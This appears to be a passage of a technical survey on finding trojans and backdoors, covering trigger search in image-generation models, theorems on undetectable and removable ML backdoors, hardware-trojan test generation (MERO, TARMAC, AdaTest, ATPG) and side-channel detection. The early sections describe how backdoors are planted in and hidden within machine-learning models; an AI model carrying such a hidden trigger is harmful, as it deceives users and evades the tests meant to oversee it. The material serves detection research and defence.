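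This is an exhaustive search, so the tester needs to try each candidate only once, provided the trigger works every time and doesn't need other words around it. If it works 80% of the time, generating two images per candidate instead of one raises the chance of seeing the payload from 80% to 96% but doubles the computation.

A tester could also pack many candidates into each prompt, just as one test vector covers many possible triggers. A Stable Diffusion prompt has room for 75 tokens, which form 74 neighbouring pairs, so this would cut the testing time from 155 years to about two. However, the other tokens might interfere with the trigger, and nobody knows what a picture of 75 unrelated word fragments should look like. Some detection methods scan the vocabulary without generating any images, which avoids both the long testing time and the need to judge pictures.

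### Activation, propagation and recognition

A test that activates the trigger can still fail to expose it. The trigger's effect also has to reach an output, and the person or program checking that output has to flag it as wrong.

Software engineers break the problem down similarly. *FLIMs* (2025), a paper on locating bugs, describes a model in which a test finds a bug only if the test reaches the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's state, the corruption spreads to an output, and the checker reports it. In a trojan or backdoor, activating the trigger meets the first two conditions.

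Let *q* be the probability that an active payload affects an output, and *r* the probability that the checker recognises the resulting error. Each random test exposes the trojan or backdoor with probability *p* × *q* × *r*, so the tester needs about 3/(*pqr*) tests instead of 3/*p*. If half of the four-signal trigger's activations never affect an output, the tester needs 60,000 vectors instead of 30,000. If *r* is zero, as when a trojan leaks a key through power consumption and the tester checks only the output bits, no number of tests is enough.

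When a circuit has a trustworthy specification, recognizing a wrong output is easy because a computer can compare billions of output bits exactly. The hard parts are activating the trojan and propagating its effect to an output.

With an image model, propagation is nearly automatic because the payload appears in the picture itself. The hard part is recognizing it, since no prompt has a single correct picture. A brand of shoe that the prompt never mentioned might look like ordinary variation. In the single-token search, many prompts are fragments of words, so testers have hardly any expected picture to compare the output with.

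False alarms add to the work. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of clean pictures, one pass through the CLIP vocabulary produces about 494 false alarms and perhaps one real trigger. The tester can generate a few more pictures for each flagged token with new seeds, since a planted payload should recur, unlike most accidents. This takes little compute and would remove many of the false alarms, but not tokens that give odd pictures every time for reasons other than a backdoor, such as a rare name that the model learned from a few unusual photographs.

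### A backdoor that no efficient black-box test can find

So far the tester has picked inputs at random or from a list. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, against some backdoors, choosing each input based on earlier outputs does not reduce the number of tests needed to far below 3/*p*.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on a sample of customers, but the firm keeps a secret key that lets it change a few details of any application so that the model approves it. According to the paper's theorem, a dishonest trainer can add this kind of backdoor to the output of any training procedure, and no efficient tester who sees only inputs and outputs can distinguish the resulting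 model from the honest version. Without the key, it is computationally infeasible to find even one input on which the two models differ.

The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. "Efficient" means that the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter, a number that sets how hard the key is to guess. A tester with unlimited time could try every input. The theorem covers models that sort inputs into two classes or predict a number within a fixed range, as long as their inputs are longer than the security parameter.

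The result is strong evidence that black-box tests alone cannot certify an arbitrary model from an untrusted supplier. It does not show that the backdoors people have planted in diffusion models are undetectable.

The theorem covers what a skilled trainer could build, using cryptography, in models that output a label or a number. Published backdoors in text-to-image models mostly come from ordinary training on poisoned samples, which the theorem does not cover. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that poisoning the data would probably fail to produce a backdoor that stays hidden from someone who can examine the model, because known statistical methods detect its traces. The theorem also depends on a space of inputs too large to search, but many published triggers are a word or a short phrase, and a tester can try each token on its own in about a day.

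The black-box condition also matters because, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues acknowledge, someone who reads the model's weights might notice their general-purpose backdoor. They also proved two white-box results for particular networks with one hidden layer (a single layer between input and output), where an efficient tester who sees every weight still can't tell a backdoored model from a clean one. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended white-box undetectability to a class of deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix and whose later layers can stretch or shrink distances only within limits. Stable Diffusion is not in that class.

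Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, found a different kind of limit that does not depend on cryptography. They gave the detector the training data and an exact description of what clean data looks like, which is more than a real buyer would have. When the set of possible training examples is infinite, every detector still does no better than chance on some combination of clean data and backdoor. For finite sets, they calculated that a detector for all backdoors is feasible only with the smallest tabular datasets, and not with the common image datasets. They stress that a detector can still work against particular kinds of backdoor, and they recommend stating which kinds a method assumes. They add that almost all published defences omit the false positive rate on clean models.

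### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer who can't detect a backdoor might still try to remove it by retraining the network. This worked on the network that Liu and colleagues built, but it isn't reliable in general. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that any neural network has an equivalent version of similar size that further training by the standard method leaves unchanged.

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) found cases where backdoors can be provably removed. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

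The starting point is an old technique for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then has it add the two results. All three answers are right more than half the time, so repeating this with new values of *u* and taking the most common result gives the correct sum almost every time. This works even if the program is wrong on *x* + *y* itself, because the user never asks for that sum directly.

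Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that similar methods remove backdoors when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function. Another version works when the answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes rules depending on only a few input bits. These methods need only black-box access and rely on assumptions about the true answers, not about the suspect model. This makes them robust against a dishonest supplier but hard to extend to pictures. A sum can be split into random parts, but there is no obvious way to split "a dog on a beach" into random prompts whose pictures would combine into the right one.

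Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied the conditions under which a defender can recognise a trigger once it has arrived as an input. They chose this task, called input-level detection, because the 2022 theorem had ruled out a general way to find backdoors beforehand. In their model, an attacker starts with a clean function, and one input is picked at random as the trigger. The attacker then alters the function so that its output changes on the trigger, but on no more than a small share *ε* of all inputs. The defender sees the full function and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger.

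With unlimited computing power, the defender can succeed almost every time if *ε* is much smaller than 1/*d*, and not otherwise. Here *d* is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how varied a class of functions is, defined as the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The defender relearns the function several times from small random samples and takes a vote of the relearned versions' answers to the suspect input. A rare trigger seldom affects the samples, so the relearned versions are mostly clean and disagree with the altered function when the trigger arrives. Rarity therefore helps the defender during use, even though it defeats a search before use.

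Once computing power is limited, whether an efficient defence exists depends on the class of functions being defended. Christiano and colleagues proved that one exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Under cryptographic assumptions, they also proved that none exists for logical circuits in general, because an attacker can scramble a circuit so thoroughly that the change is unrecognisable. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, take especially little computation to defend when all inputs are equally likely. Changing a tree's answer for very few inputs takes an unusually long series of questions, so the defender only has to count the questions the suspect input passes through.

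All of these defences depend on the trigger being chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, the original and altered functions might be interchangeable, leaving no way to tell which one was tampered with. Real attackers do choose their triggers, though they may have little control over which inputs a model treats as normal. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists even for shallow circuits, which are far simpler than an image model.

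## How often do logic tests activate an unknown hardware trojan?

On small benchmark circuits, the best purpose-built test sets activate more than 90% of the triggers researchers hide, often where random vectors activate none. On two complete processors, one of the best methods activated only 55% and 59% of the triggers. Nearly all published figures are for triggers made of rare nodes in a circuit whose netlist the tester can read.

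### Why factory tests are a poor guide

Factory tests look for one faulty signal at a time. To check whether a wire is stuck at 1, the tester needs an input vector that should set it to 0 and an output where the difference would show. Automatic test pattern generation (ATPG) software finds such vectors. One vector can check many wires, so a fairly short test set covers nearly all of them. A trojan's trigger usually depends on several signals at once. Dupuis and colleagues compare searching for it to testing for several wires stuck together, which takes an enormous amount of computation if any combination of signals could be involved.

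Lyu and Mishra's five-input circuit from the previous section shows the difference. A vector is a string of five bits, one for each input from *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>5</sub>, and four internal signals matter.

| Signal | Rare value | Inputs that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | *x*<sub>1</sub> = 0 and *x*<sub>4</sub> = 0 |
| B | 1 | *x*<sub>2</sub> = 1 and *x*<sub>3</sub> = 0 |
| C | 1 | *x*<sub>3</sub> = 0 and *x*<sub>4</sub> = 0 |
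| D | 0 | *x*<sub>3</sub> and *x*<sub>4</sub> differ, and *x*<sub>5</sub> = 0 |

Suppose a foundry has added a trojan that acts when A, B and C all take their rare values. The vectors 00101, 01011, 10000 and 10100 set A, B, C and D respectively to their rare values, each leaving the other three signals at their common values. If a tester can observe all four signals, these vectors are enough to find any stuck-at fault on them. But none of them activates the trojan, so the chip passes, although the vector 01000 would activate it.

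The first test generator aimed at trojans dates from 2008. As Dupuis and colleagues describe it, the program listed combinations of hard-to-control signals as possible triggers and hard-to-observe signals as possible payloads, then used ATPG to look for a test vector for each pairing. Such a list soon becomes too long, so later methods don't build one.

### MERO: activating every rare node many times

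Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues published MERO (Multiple Excitation of Rare Occurrence) in 2009. It aims to drive each rare node to its rare value at least *N* times, using different vectors. Each time one trigger signal takes its rare value, there is another chance that the others will take theirs at the same time.

The program first simulates the circuit with random vectors, typically 100,000, and records which nodes are rare. It sorts the vectors by how many rare nodes each one activates. Starting with the vector that activates the most, it flips one bit at a time and keeps a flip only if more rare nodes reach their rare values. It stops when every rare node has reached its target of *N* or when it runs out of vectors.

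In the small circuit, the random vector 01010 activates B and D. Flipping any of the first three bits brings no improvement, so MERO undoes those flips. Flipping the fourth gives 01000, which loses D but gains A and C, activating the trojan. The vector 10100 activates only D. Flipping its first bit gives 00100, which activates A and D, but no further single flip improves on that. MERO would have to flip *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub> together to reach the trigger. Its results therefore depend heavily on its random starting vectors.

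*N* is usually set to 1,000. With otherwise random vectors, the activation formula would give a 95% chance of hitting the trigger only if, when one signal had its rare value, the others also all had theirs at least 3 times in 1,000. In a trigger of eight independent signals that each take their rare value a tenth of the time, the other seven would all do so about once in ten million times.

Lyu and Mishra found the same weakness in practice. In the larger circuits, some very rare nodes almost never reached their rare values, while easier ones reached theirs far more than 1,000 times. In a small circuit called c5315, MERO activated only 50.6% of the eight-signal triggers they tried, even though every rare node reached the target.

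### TARMAC: looking for signals that go together

Lyu and Mishra's own method, TARMAC, starts from combinations of rare nodes. It represents each rare node as a point in a graph and connects two points if some input gives both nodes their rare values. A clique is a group of points that are all connected to each other. The nodes in any trigger that can occur must form a clique, because some input has to give all of them their rare values at once.

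The reverse isn't always true, since A, B and D are compatible in pairs but not all together. TARMAC therefore also checks the whole group with a solver, a program that either finds an input meeting a set of logical conditions or shows that none exists. A compatible group is maximal if no other rare node can join it.

The small circuit has three maximal groups: A with B and C, A with D, and B with D. The vectors 01000, 01100 and 11010 activate these groups. Every possible trigger made from the four signals lies inside one of the groups, so the three vectors activate all such triggers. No shorter test set could do this, because if one vector activated two maximal groups, all their signals would be compatible and would form a single larger group.

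Real circuits can have far too many maximal groups to list, so TARMAC samples them. It picks a rare node at random, then adds others in random order, skipping any that the solver finds incompatible with the group. When no more nodes can be added, the solver generates a vector that activates the whole group. In the small circuit, a vector generated this way has a 7 in 12 chance of activating the trojan, compared with 1 in 16 for a random vector.

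Lyu and Mishra compared the methods on seven standard academic test circuits from the ISCAS collections, plus a memory controller and a MIPS processor. For each circuit they drew 1,000 random eight-signal triggers and confirmed that each could occur. A node counted as rare if it took one of its two values less than 10% of the time, or less than 0.5% in the two largest circuits. TARMAC used the same number of test vectors as MERO, while the random test sets had 100,000, or a million for the two largest circuits.

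| Circuit | Vectors (MERO and TARMAC) | Random coverage | MERO coverage | TARMAC coverage | MERO hours | TARMAC hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c2670 | 6,820 | 0.3% | 38.2% | 100% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| c5315 | 9,232 | 1.1% | 50.6% | 98.8% | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| c6288 | 5,044 | 18.9% | 76.6% | 95.0% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| c7552 | 14,914 | 0% | 5.6% | 66.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| s13207 | 44,534 | 0% | 1.9% | 94.4% | 4.2 | 1.5 |
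| s15850 | 39,101 | 0% | 3.0% | 88.7% | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| s35932 | 4,047 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 13.8 | 0.5 |
| Memory controller | 28,542 | 0% | 0% | 98.6% | 24.9 | 4.4 |
| MIPS processor | 25,042 | 0% | 0.2% | 95.6% | 76.1 | 5.4 |

On average, random vectors covered 13.4% of the triggers, MERO 30.7% and TARMAC 93.1%. In c2670, a single TARMAC vector activated 51.4% of the triggers, more than MERO's whole test set. TARMAC also runs well in parallel, taking about six and a half minutes for the MIPS test set with 64 threads.

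Increasing the trigger size reduces MERO's activation rate much more than TARMAC's. In c2670, MERO did well on four-signal triggers but activated fewer than 5% of those with 16 signals. TARMAC activated all the 16-signal triggers with fewer than 100 vectors. Lyu and Mishra explain this by the size of the groups. If maximal groups contain around 200 signals, an eight-signal trigger probably lies inside many of them, and TARMAC needs to sample only one of those. If they contain only about 20, far fewer groups include the trigger, and random sampling can easily miss it. The s35932 circuit is easy for every method because many of its rare nodes can take their rare values together.

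### Learning which inputs to try

MERO got stuck at 00100 because it accepts only flips that immediately increase the number of active rare nodes. A program that also took later gains into account could flip *x*<sub>3</sub>, which leaves that number unchanged, and then flip *x*<sub>2</sub>, which activates the trojan. Reinforcement learning is a natural way to build such a program, because it uses rewards to train a program to choose actions that lead to the best results over time.

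Pan and Mishra applied reinforcement learning to MERO's bit-flipping in 2021. Their method also takes into account how easily the inputs can control a signal and how easily the outputs reveal it. In *AdaTest*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) regard Pan and Mishra's method as ordinary machine learning rather than reinforcement learning, because they see no sequence of decisions in how it generates tests.

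AdaTest builds up its test set in rounds. A solver supplies the first vectors, chosen to activate different groups of rare nodes. Each round then generates 200 candidates, scores them and keeps the best 80. The score is a weighted sum,

reward = *λ*<sub>1</sub>*V*<sub>rare</sub> + *λ*<sub>2</sub>*V*<sub>test</sub> + *λ*<sub>3</sub>*V*<sub>new</sub>,

where *V*<sub>rare</sub> is higher when the rare nodes are closer to a target of 20 activations each, *V*<sub>test</sub> depends on how controllable and observable the active rare nodes are, and *V*<sub>new</sub> measures how much the circuit's internal values differ from those under earlier vectors. If the test set for the small circuit already contained 11010, which activates B and D, then 01000 would score well on the first and third terms. It activates A and C for the first time and changes three of the four internal signals.

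Chen and colleagues inserted 50 different trojans into each of 12 circuits, with three rare nodes per trigger, and ran AdaTest 20 times on each trojan. AdaTest activated 98% of the trojans on average. Their own re-implementation of MERO activated 83%, and TRIAGE, an earlier method that generates test vectors with a genetic algorithm, activated 69%. In the circuit c7552, AdaTest activated every trojan with 1,600 vectors and 40 seconds of computation, while MERO took over five hours and activated half. AdaTest's lowest rate was 82%, on the circuit seq.

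These triggers have only three signals, which helps explain why MERO did so much better here than in Lyu and Mishra's tests. AdaTest's test sets are short partly because it stops as soon as it activates the hidden trojan. On a clean chip, a tester would have to run it to the end.

Chen and colleagues use "trigger coverage" for the share of individual trigger nodes that a test set activates, and "trojan coverage" for the share of complete triggers. In c7552, MERO reached 100% trigger coverage but only 50% trojan coverage. Every node took its rare value at some point, but for half of the triggers, the three nodes never did so at the same time, as in the factory test of the small circuit.

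### Turning the factory's software on trojans

Solvers scale poorly to large circuits because the logical conditions become too long, but commercial ATPG tools already handle large designs. *Scalable Detection of Hardware Trojans using ATPG-based Activation of Rare Events* (Jayasena and Mishra, 2023) uses these tools to find trojans. To get a vector that sets a signal to 0, it uses the tool to generate a test for that signal being stuck at 1.

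Their first method, ND-ATPG, has the same goal as MERO. An ATPG tool normally returns one vector per fault, so to get more, the program flips one input bit of the previous vector, fixes that bit as a constraint and runs the tool again. In the small circuit, a search for C = 1 might return 10000, then 00000, then 01000, and the last one activates the trojan. The tool searches for vectors that activate each rare node, so it doesn't depend on lucky random vectors. In one module of a digital-signature circuit, with *N* = 100, ND-ATPG activated about 780 of 1,000 rare nodes the full 100 times and most of the others nearly as often. MERO never activated about 340 of the 1,000.

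The second method, MC-ATPG, uses the same kind of graph as TARMAC. It lists the maximal cliques, those that no other node can join, and uses the ATPG tool to search for one vector for each. The small circuit's graph has two maximal cliques. For A, B and C, the tool would return 01000 or 01001, either of which activates the trojan. For A, B and D, no such vector exists. MC-ATPG builds the graph faster than TARMAC because one query compares a node with all the others. For 130 rare nodes, it makes 130 queries instead of checking 8,385 pairs separately.

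Jayasena and Mishra also consider rare branches, which are parts of the hardware code that run only under unusual conditions. They add a signal that becomes 1 when such a branch runs, so ATPG can treat the signal as another rare node.

On seven ISCAS circuits, with 1,000 triggers of one to six signals each, average coverage was 29.8% for MERO, 72.8% for TARMAC, 93.7% for Pan and Mishra's method, 94.2% for ND-ATPG and 100% for MC-ATPG. Here a node counted as rare if it took its rare value less than 20% of the time.

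### When later teams re-ran the earlier methods

In Lyu and Mishra's paper, TARMAC averaged 91.9% on the same seven circuits with larger triggers and rarer nodes, both of which should have made the task harder. The differences for individual circuits are sometimes much greater.

| Circuit | MERO, Lyu and Mishra | MERO, Jayasena and Mishra | TARMAC, Lyu and Mishra | TARMAC, Jayasena and Mishra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
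| c2670 | 38.2% | 27.6% | 100% | 87.8% |
| c7552 | 5.6% | 39.1% | 66.5% | 47.1% |
| s13207 | 1.9% | 8.2% | 94.4% | 71.3% |
| s35932 | 100% | 15.2% | 100% | 80.4% |

One reason is that Jayasena and Mishra left out scan chains, which makes the circuits with names beginning in "s" harder to test. The "c" circuits have no stored state, so scan chains can't explain their results. The two papers also drew triggers from different sets of nodes. In c2670, Lyu and Mishra counted 43 rare nodes, while Jayasena and Mishra counted 299. Mishra co-wrote both papers, so a poor re-implementation by a rival team is an unlikely explanation. Coverage depends on the set-up as well as the method, so readers can't safely compare figures from different papers.

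TARMAC did better in a third set of tests. In *RareLS*, Meng, Yu and colleagues measured how many vectors TARMAC needed to activate every trigger in sets of up to 1,000, where each trigger had 10 to 12 signals. One vector was enough for c2670, while c7552 needed between 9,896 and 26,777. On s13207 and s15850, TARMAC had activated between 99.1% and 99.9% of the triggers when it reached its 120-hour limit, in most cases after more than a million vectors. Lyu and Mishra had reached 94.4% on s13207 with 44,534 vectors. The last few triggers can therefore take far more vectors to activate than all the others.

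Coverage also falls as circuits grow. Jayasena and Mishra tried triggers of one to ten signals, chosen from the 130 rarest nodes in each design. In a small module of the RISCY processor with 3,723 signals, MC-ATPG activated all the triggers and TARMAC activated 88.5%. In a larger module with 13,833 signals, the figures were 74.5% and 67.9%. On the whole processor, with 352,968 signals, TARMAC failed to start, and MC-ATPG reached 59% after more than five days. On a second processor, with 497,843 signals, coverage reached 55% after more than six days. Coverage was higher, at 91% and 82%, on two encryption and signature circuits of about 100,000 signals. Jayasena and Mishra expect that running the queries in parallel would cut the time and that allowing more time per query would raise coverage.

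### What the coverage figures assume

Trigger coverage is estimated from a random sample of triggers. If a test set activates all 1,000 sampled triggers, the 3/*N* rule gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 3 in 1,000 triggers of that kind. A circuit with 1,000 rare nodes has about 2.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> groups of eight, so missing even a much smaller share could leave a vast number of triggers untested. Attackers also choose their triggers deliberately, so the share missed does not measure their chance of escaping detection.

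Every method described so far targets triggers made of rare nodes. This is reasonable if the attacker wants the trojan to survive ordinary testing, but Dupuis and colleagues call the assumption very restrictive. These methods can still work when a trigger includes some common nodes, because a vector that activates the rare ones will often satisfy a few common ones by chance. Lyu and Mishra tested TARMAC on nine Trust-Hub trojans without giving it the altered netlists, and it activated eight, including one with 14 trigger signals, five of which were not rare. But when triggers do not come from rare nodes at all, Liu, Jayasena and colleagues (2023) found in *TroLL* that even specially adapted test generators offer only limited improvement over random sampling.

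Raising the threshold for what counts as rare adds possible triggers to the list but slows test generation. Jayasena and Mishra suggest that a designer could also add suspicious signals by hand. Both options require the netlist, which the buyer of a finished chip usually doesn't have.

The figures also mostly concern combinational triggers and depend on how much of the circuit's state the tester can set. TARMAC treats every stored bit as one the tester can set freely through a scan chain. Without scan chains, the tester has to bring the circuit into the right state through a series of ordinary inputs. Jayasena and Mishra measured the difference on ten Trust-Hub versions of an AES encryption circuit, whose trojans have triggers in rare branches. With scan chains, ND-ATPG activated all the rare branches in each circuit within 11 seconds. Without them, it took between 4 and 17 hours per circuit,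 and activated all the rare branches in only one circuit and between 20% and 75% of them in the others. MERO, also without scan chains, activated no rare branches in eight of the ten circuits after 15 hours.

A foundry that can alter the chip can also alter its test circuitry. Flottes, Dupuis and colleagues (2015) showed in *On the Limitations of Logic Testing for Detecting Hardware Trojans Horses* that a very small change could stop scan-based tests from activating a trojan. They then looked for test vectors that would activate six three-signal triggers in an AES circuit without relying on ordinary scan tests. A commercial ATPG tool found a suitable vector for only one trigger. Their own procedure, designed for this situation, found vectors for five, but they expect it to struggle with complex circuits. They concluded that testers must first check the test infrastructure, possibly with physical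 measurements or optical inspection.

This is a more serious objection to scan-based coverage figures than the slowness of the search. A 95% score in simulation applies to the finished chip only if the chip responds to scan tests as the simulated netlist does, which the tester has to establish separately.

### Designing circuits with fewer rare nodes

A designer can make testing easier by giving the attacker fewer rare nodes to use. The same function can often be built from different gates, and some arrangements have fewer rare nodes than others.

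Jayasena and Mishra (2023), in *Design for Trust Utilizing Rareness Reduction*, found that circuits with less area generally have fewer rare nodes. One of their examples outputs 1 if A, C and D are all 1, or if A, B and D are all 1. A direct design computes these two combinations separately, and each is 1 for only an eighth of random inputs. A smaller design with the same output first checks whether D is 1 together with B or C, then combines the result with A. Its rarest signal is 1 for three sixteenths of random inputs.

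Area reduction shrank five larger designs, including a small processor and two encryption or signature circuits, by 4.8% to 12.1% and cut their number of rare nodes by 3.4% to 11.8%. Generating tests then took 5.8% to 13.6% less time with MERO and 17.9% to 28.4% less with TARMAC. These gains are modest, but designers often want this optimisation anyway.

Meng and colleagues got much larger reductions by targeting rare nodes directly. Their program, RareLS, works during synthesis, the step that produces the netlist. It first looks for ways to rebuild a signal from others already in the circuit, so that rare ones become unnecessary. It then chooses larger standard gates that contain some of the remaining rare signals internally, so they no longer appear as wires in the netlist.

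In 15 circuits that had already gone through area reduction, RareLS removed another 63.4% of the rare nodes on average, while increasing area by 4.0%, delay by 1.9% and power by 6.2%. It removed all 28 rare nodes from a multiplier, c6288, but only 23% of those in a divider. A circuit that computes sines lost 65% of its rare nodes, but its area grew by 21% and its delay by 35%.

Fewer rare nodes mean far fewer combinations. In c3540, RareLS cut the number of rare nodes from 84 to 32, and the number of three-signal triggers that could occur fell from 63,420 to 4,108. Across eight circuits, the average reduction was 93%. Test length also fell by at least 81% on average, though s15850 still needed 384,501 vectors. To activate all the sampled ten-signal triggers in c7552, TARMAC needed 64 vectors instead of 9,896, and the time to generate them fell from 144 seconds to about one second.

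These figures use a rarity threshold of 10% and count only triggers built from nodes below that threshold. RareLS does not address triggers that use other signals. Hiding a rare signal inside a larger gate makes the signal harder for an attacker to find, but it still exists in the silicon. Only the chip's designer can use this approach.

### Processors whose design the tester cannot see

Most buyers of a standard processor get a manual and a datasheet, but no netlist or access to the scan chains. In *COVERT*, Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) tried to make up for this missing information by learning from a different processor. Two chips that run the same instructions need many of the same internal mechanisms, such as one that reloads a memory cache, even if their circuits differ. A program that causes a rare internal event on one chip may therefore cause it on the other.

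COVERT starts with an open-source processor similar to the one under test. It runs ordinary benchmark programs on a simulation of that processor and records which signals rarely change. Software traces these signals back through the hardware code, and a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, describes the event behind each one, such as a misaligned memory access. The model then writes a short program to cause that event. If the program doesn't compile, never finishes or fails to cause the event, the model tries again, given the error and examples of successful programs. A buyer could then run the resulting test programs on the real chip.

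Hasan and colleagues used an OpenRISC processor called Cappuccino as the known design and tested the programs on two others, Marocchino and PicoRV32. Marocchino has the same instruction set as Cappuccino but a different internal organisation. PicoRV32 has a different instruction set, so the language model translated the programs. A single-wire signal counted as rare if it took its less common value in at most 5% of clock cycles, and a group of wires counted as rare if it changed in at most 5% of cycles.

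On Marocchino, the programs activated 253 of 304 rare events, or 83%. They activated every rare event in the part that decodes instructions, but only about 79% in the parts that fetch instructions and access memory. On PicoRV32, they activated 86 of 101. The team also tested combinations of several events as a stand-in for sequential triggers, and coverage ranged from about 60% in the instruction-fetching part to nearly 100% in the decoding and arithmetic parts.

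The 83% isn't comparable with TARMAC's 95.6% on the MIPS processor. Each event in the experiments behind the 83% corresponds to a single signal, so the figure is closer to the share of rare nodes activated than to the share of eight-signal triggers activated. On c7552, MERO's tests activated 100% of the rare nodes but only 50% of the eight-signal triggers.

Both test processors were also open-source designs running in simulation, so Hasan and colleagues could count the events inside them. A buyer with a sealed chip could run the same programs but could not measure their coverage. Hasan and colleagues measured only whether the events occurred, while a buyer would also have to recognise a payload from the programs' results, for example by comparing them with a trusted simulator of the instruction set.

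They expect coverage to drop when the target has features that the known design lacks, such as memory protection or error correction. They suggest drawing events from several open-source processors and adding random code before each test to vary the chip's state. Some of the current gaps arose because the language model tended to write small loops, while many events in the instruction-fetching unit need large, long-running programs that jump between distant pieces of code. Much stronger code-writing models have appeared since, so these gaps may be easier to close than the ones caused by unknown hardware.

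## Can physical measurement or inspection reveal a hardware trojan that stays dormant?

Physical checks can reveal some dormant trojans, because extra circuitry draws current, slows signals and takes up space even if its payload never runs. Small trojans are hard to detect with electrical measurements, because their effects are often smaller than the normal differences between chips. Microscope images have exposed changes to single logic cells among hundreds of thousands, but taking the images destroys the chip.

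### What a dormant trojan changes

A trigger has to connect to some of the chip's signals. Each connection adds a little capacitance, or electrical load, to a wire, so the signal on that wire takes slightly longer to change between 0 and 1. In *Trojan Detection in Digital Systems Using Current Sensing of Pulse Propagation*, Deyati, Chatterjee and Muldrey proposed detecting trojans through this load, which is present even if the trigger never activates.

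The trojan's gates also consume power. UNM's *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), a set of lecture slides from the University of New Mexico, gives a formula for a chip's power consumption *P*. In slightly simplified form, it is

*P* = *E* × *f* × *N* + *I*<sub>leak</sub> × *V*.

The first term is dynamic power, where *E* is the energy a gate uses each time it switches, *f* is the clock frequency and *N* is the number of gates that switch per clock cycle. The second is static power, where *V* is the supply voltage and *I*<sub>leak</sub> is the leakage current, which passes through transistors even when nothing switches.

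A dormant trojan's transistors add to the chip's leakage power. The trojan also adds to dynamic power whenever changes in its trigger's inputs make one of its gates switch. Slowing the clock reduces dynamic power but not leakage, so a tester can separate the two by measuring at different clock speeds.

### Why a small trojan disappears in process variation

Suppose clean chips of one design draw 100 milliamps on average during a test, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 5 milliamps. The tester flags any chip that draws more than 108.2 milliamps. If the currents follow a bell curve, this threshold flags 5% of clean chips.

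A trojan that adds 10 milliamps pushes 64% of the altered chips over the limit, compared with 7% for one that adds 1 milliamp and 5.2% for one that adds 0.1 milliamps. At 0.1 milliamps, the test is hardly better than flagging chips at random. The signal-to-noise ratio, here the trojan's current divided by the standard deviation, is 2 at 10 milliamps and 0.02 at 0.1 milliamps. Measuring the same chip many times averages out the instrument's noise but not the chip's own deviation, which is the same every time.

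Real variation can be larger than this. *MERS* (Huang, Bhunia and Mishra, 2016) cites differences of up to 20 times in leakage power and 30% in delay for one older manufacturing process.

A tester can do better by comparing several measurements of each chip. A chip that draws 5% more current than average at one moment will often draw about 5% more at other moments, so the ratio of its currents at two moments varies much less from chip to chip than the current itself. If that ratio has a standard deviation of 0.02% among clean chips, a trojan that adds 0.1% to the current at just one of the two moments shifts the ratio by five standard deviations, which is easy to detect.

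### IC fingerprinting

In *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting*, Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007) turned this kind of comparison into a detection method by adapting techniques that code-breakers use to extract secret keys from a device's power consumption.

The tester takes a few chips from a batch and runs a fixed set of tests on them, recording side channels such as power, temperature and electromagnetic emission. Averaging many recordings removes most of the measurement noise. The remaining differences between the chips show how much process variation to expect, and the tester uses them to build a fingerprint for the whole batch. The fingerprint is useful only if these chips are clean, so the tester then compares them with the original design by taking them apart layer by layer, which destroys them. The tester runs the same tests on the rest of the batch and uses a statistical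 test to check whether each chip fits the fingerprint.

Besides comparing total power, the statistical test finds combinations of measurements that hardly vary among clean chips, such as the ratio of readings at two moments, and checks whether a suspect chip stands out on them.

According to UNM, Agrawal's team simulated the power consumption of AES and RSA encryption circuits. They added trojans occupying 0.01% to 10% of the chip, with triggers based on counters or on comparing values, and simulated process variation of 2%, 5% and 7.5%. The method detected trojans as small as roughly 0.1% to 0.01% of the main circuit's size. The team expected that finding even smaller trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require changes to how companies design chips.

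That is a serious limit. In a chip with 100 million transistors, 0.01% is 10,000 transistors. A trojan of 100 gates, at about four transistors per gate, would have about 400, or 1/25 as many.

In 2008, Jin and Makris applied the same idea to delay in simulations that UNM also describes. Their encryption circuit had 64 outputs, so 163 test patterns gave them 10,432 delays per chip. They used a standard statistical method to reduce these to three numbers, plotted each clean chip as a point in three dimensions, and drew a boundary around the points. A chip that falls outside the boundary is suspect.

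### MERS and partial activation

A tester can choose inputs that make a trojan switch more while the rest of the chip switches less. Huang and colleagues designed MERS (Multiple Excitation of Rare Switching) to find such inputs. It extends MERO, which drives each rare node to its rare value many times.

Partial activation of a trigger can help a current measurement reveal a trojan, even though a logic test misses the trojan if a single trigger signal is missing. Suppose a trigger has eight independent signals, each at its rare value a tenth of the time. Four AND gates combine the signals in pairs, and further gates combine those results. The whole trigger activates about once in 100 million random vectors, but in about 4% of vectors at least one of the first four gates outputs a 1. Each gate draws a little current when it switches.

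Switching happens between one vector and the next, so MERS works with pairs of vectors. It counts how often each rare node changes from its common value to its rare one, and the usual target is 1,000 changes per node. Its search works like MERO's, except that it keeps a bit flip if the flip makes more rare nodes switch.

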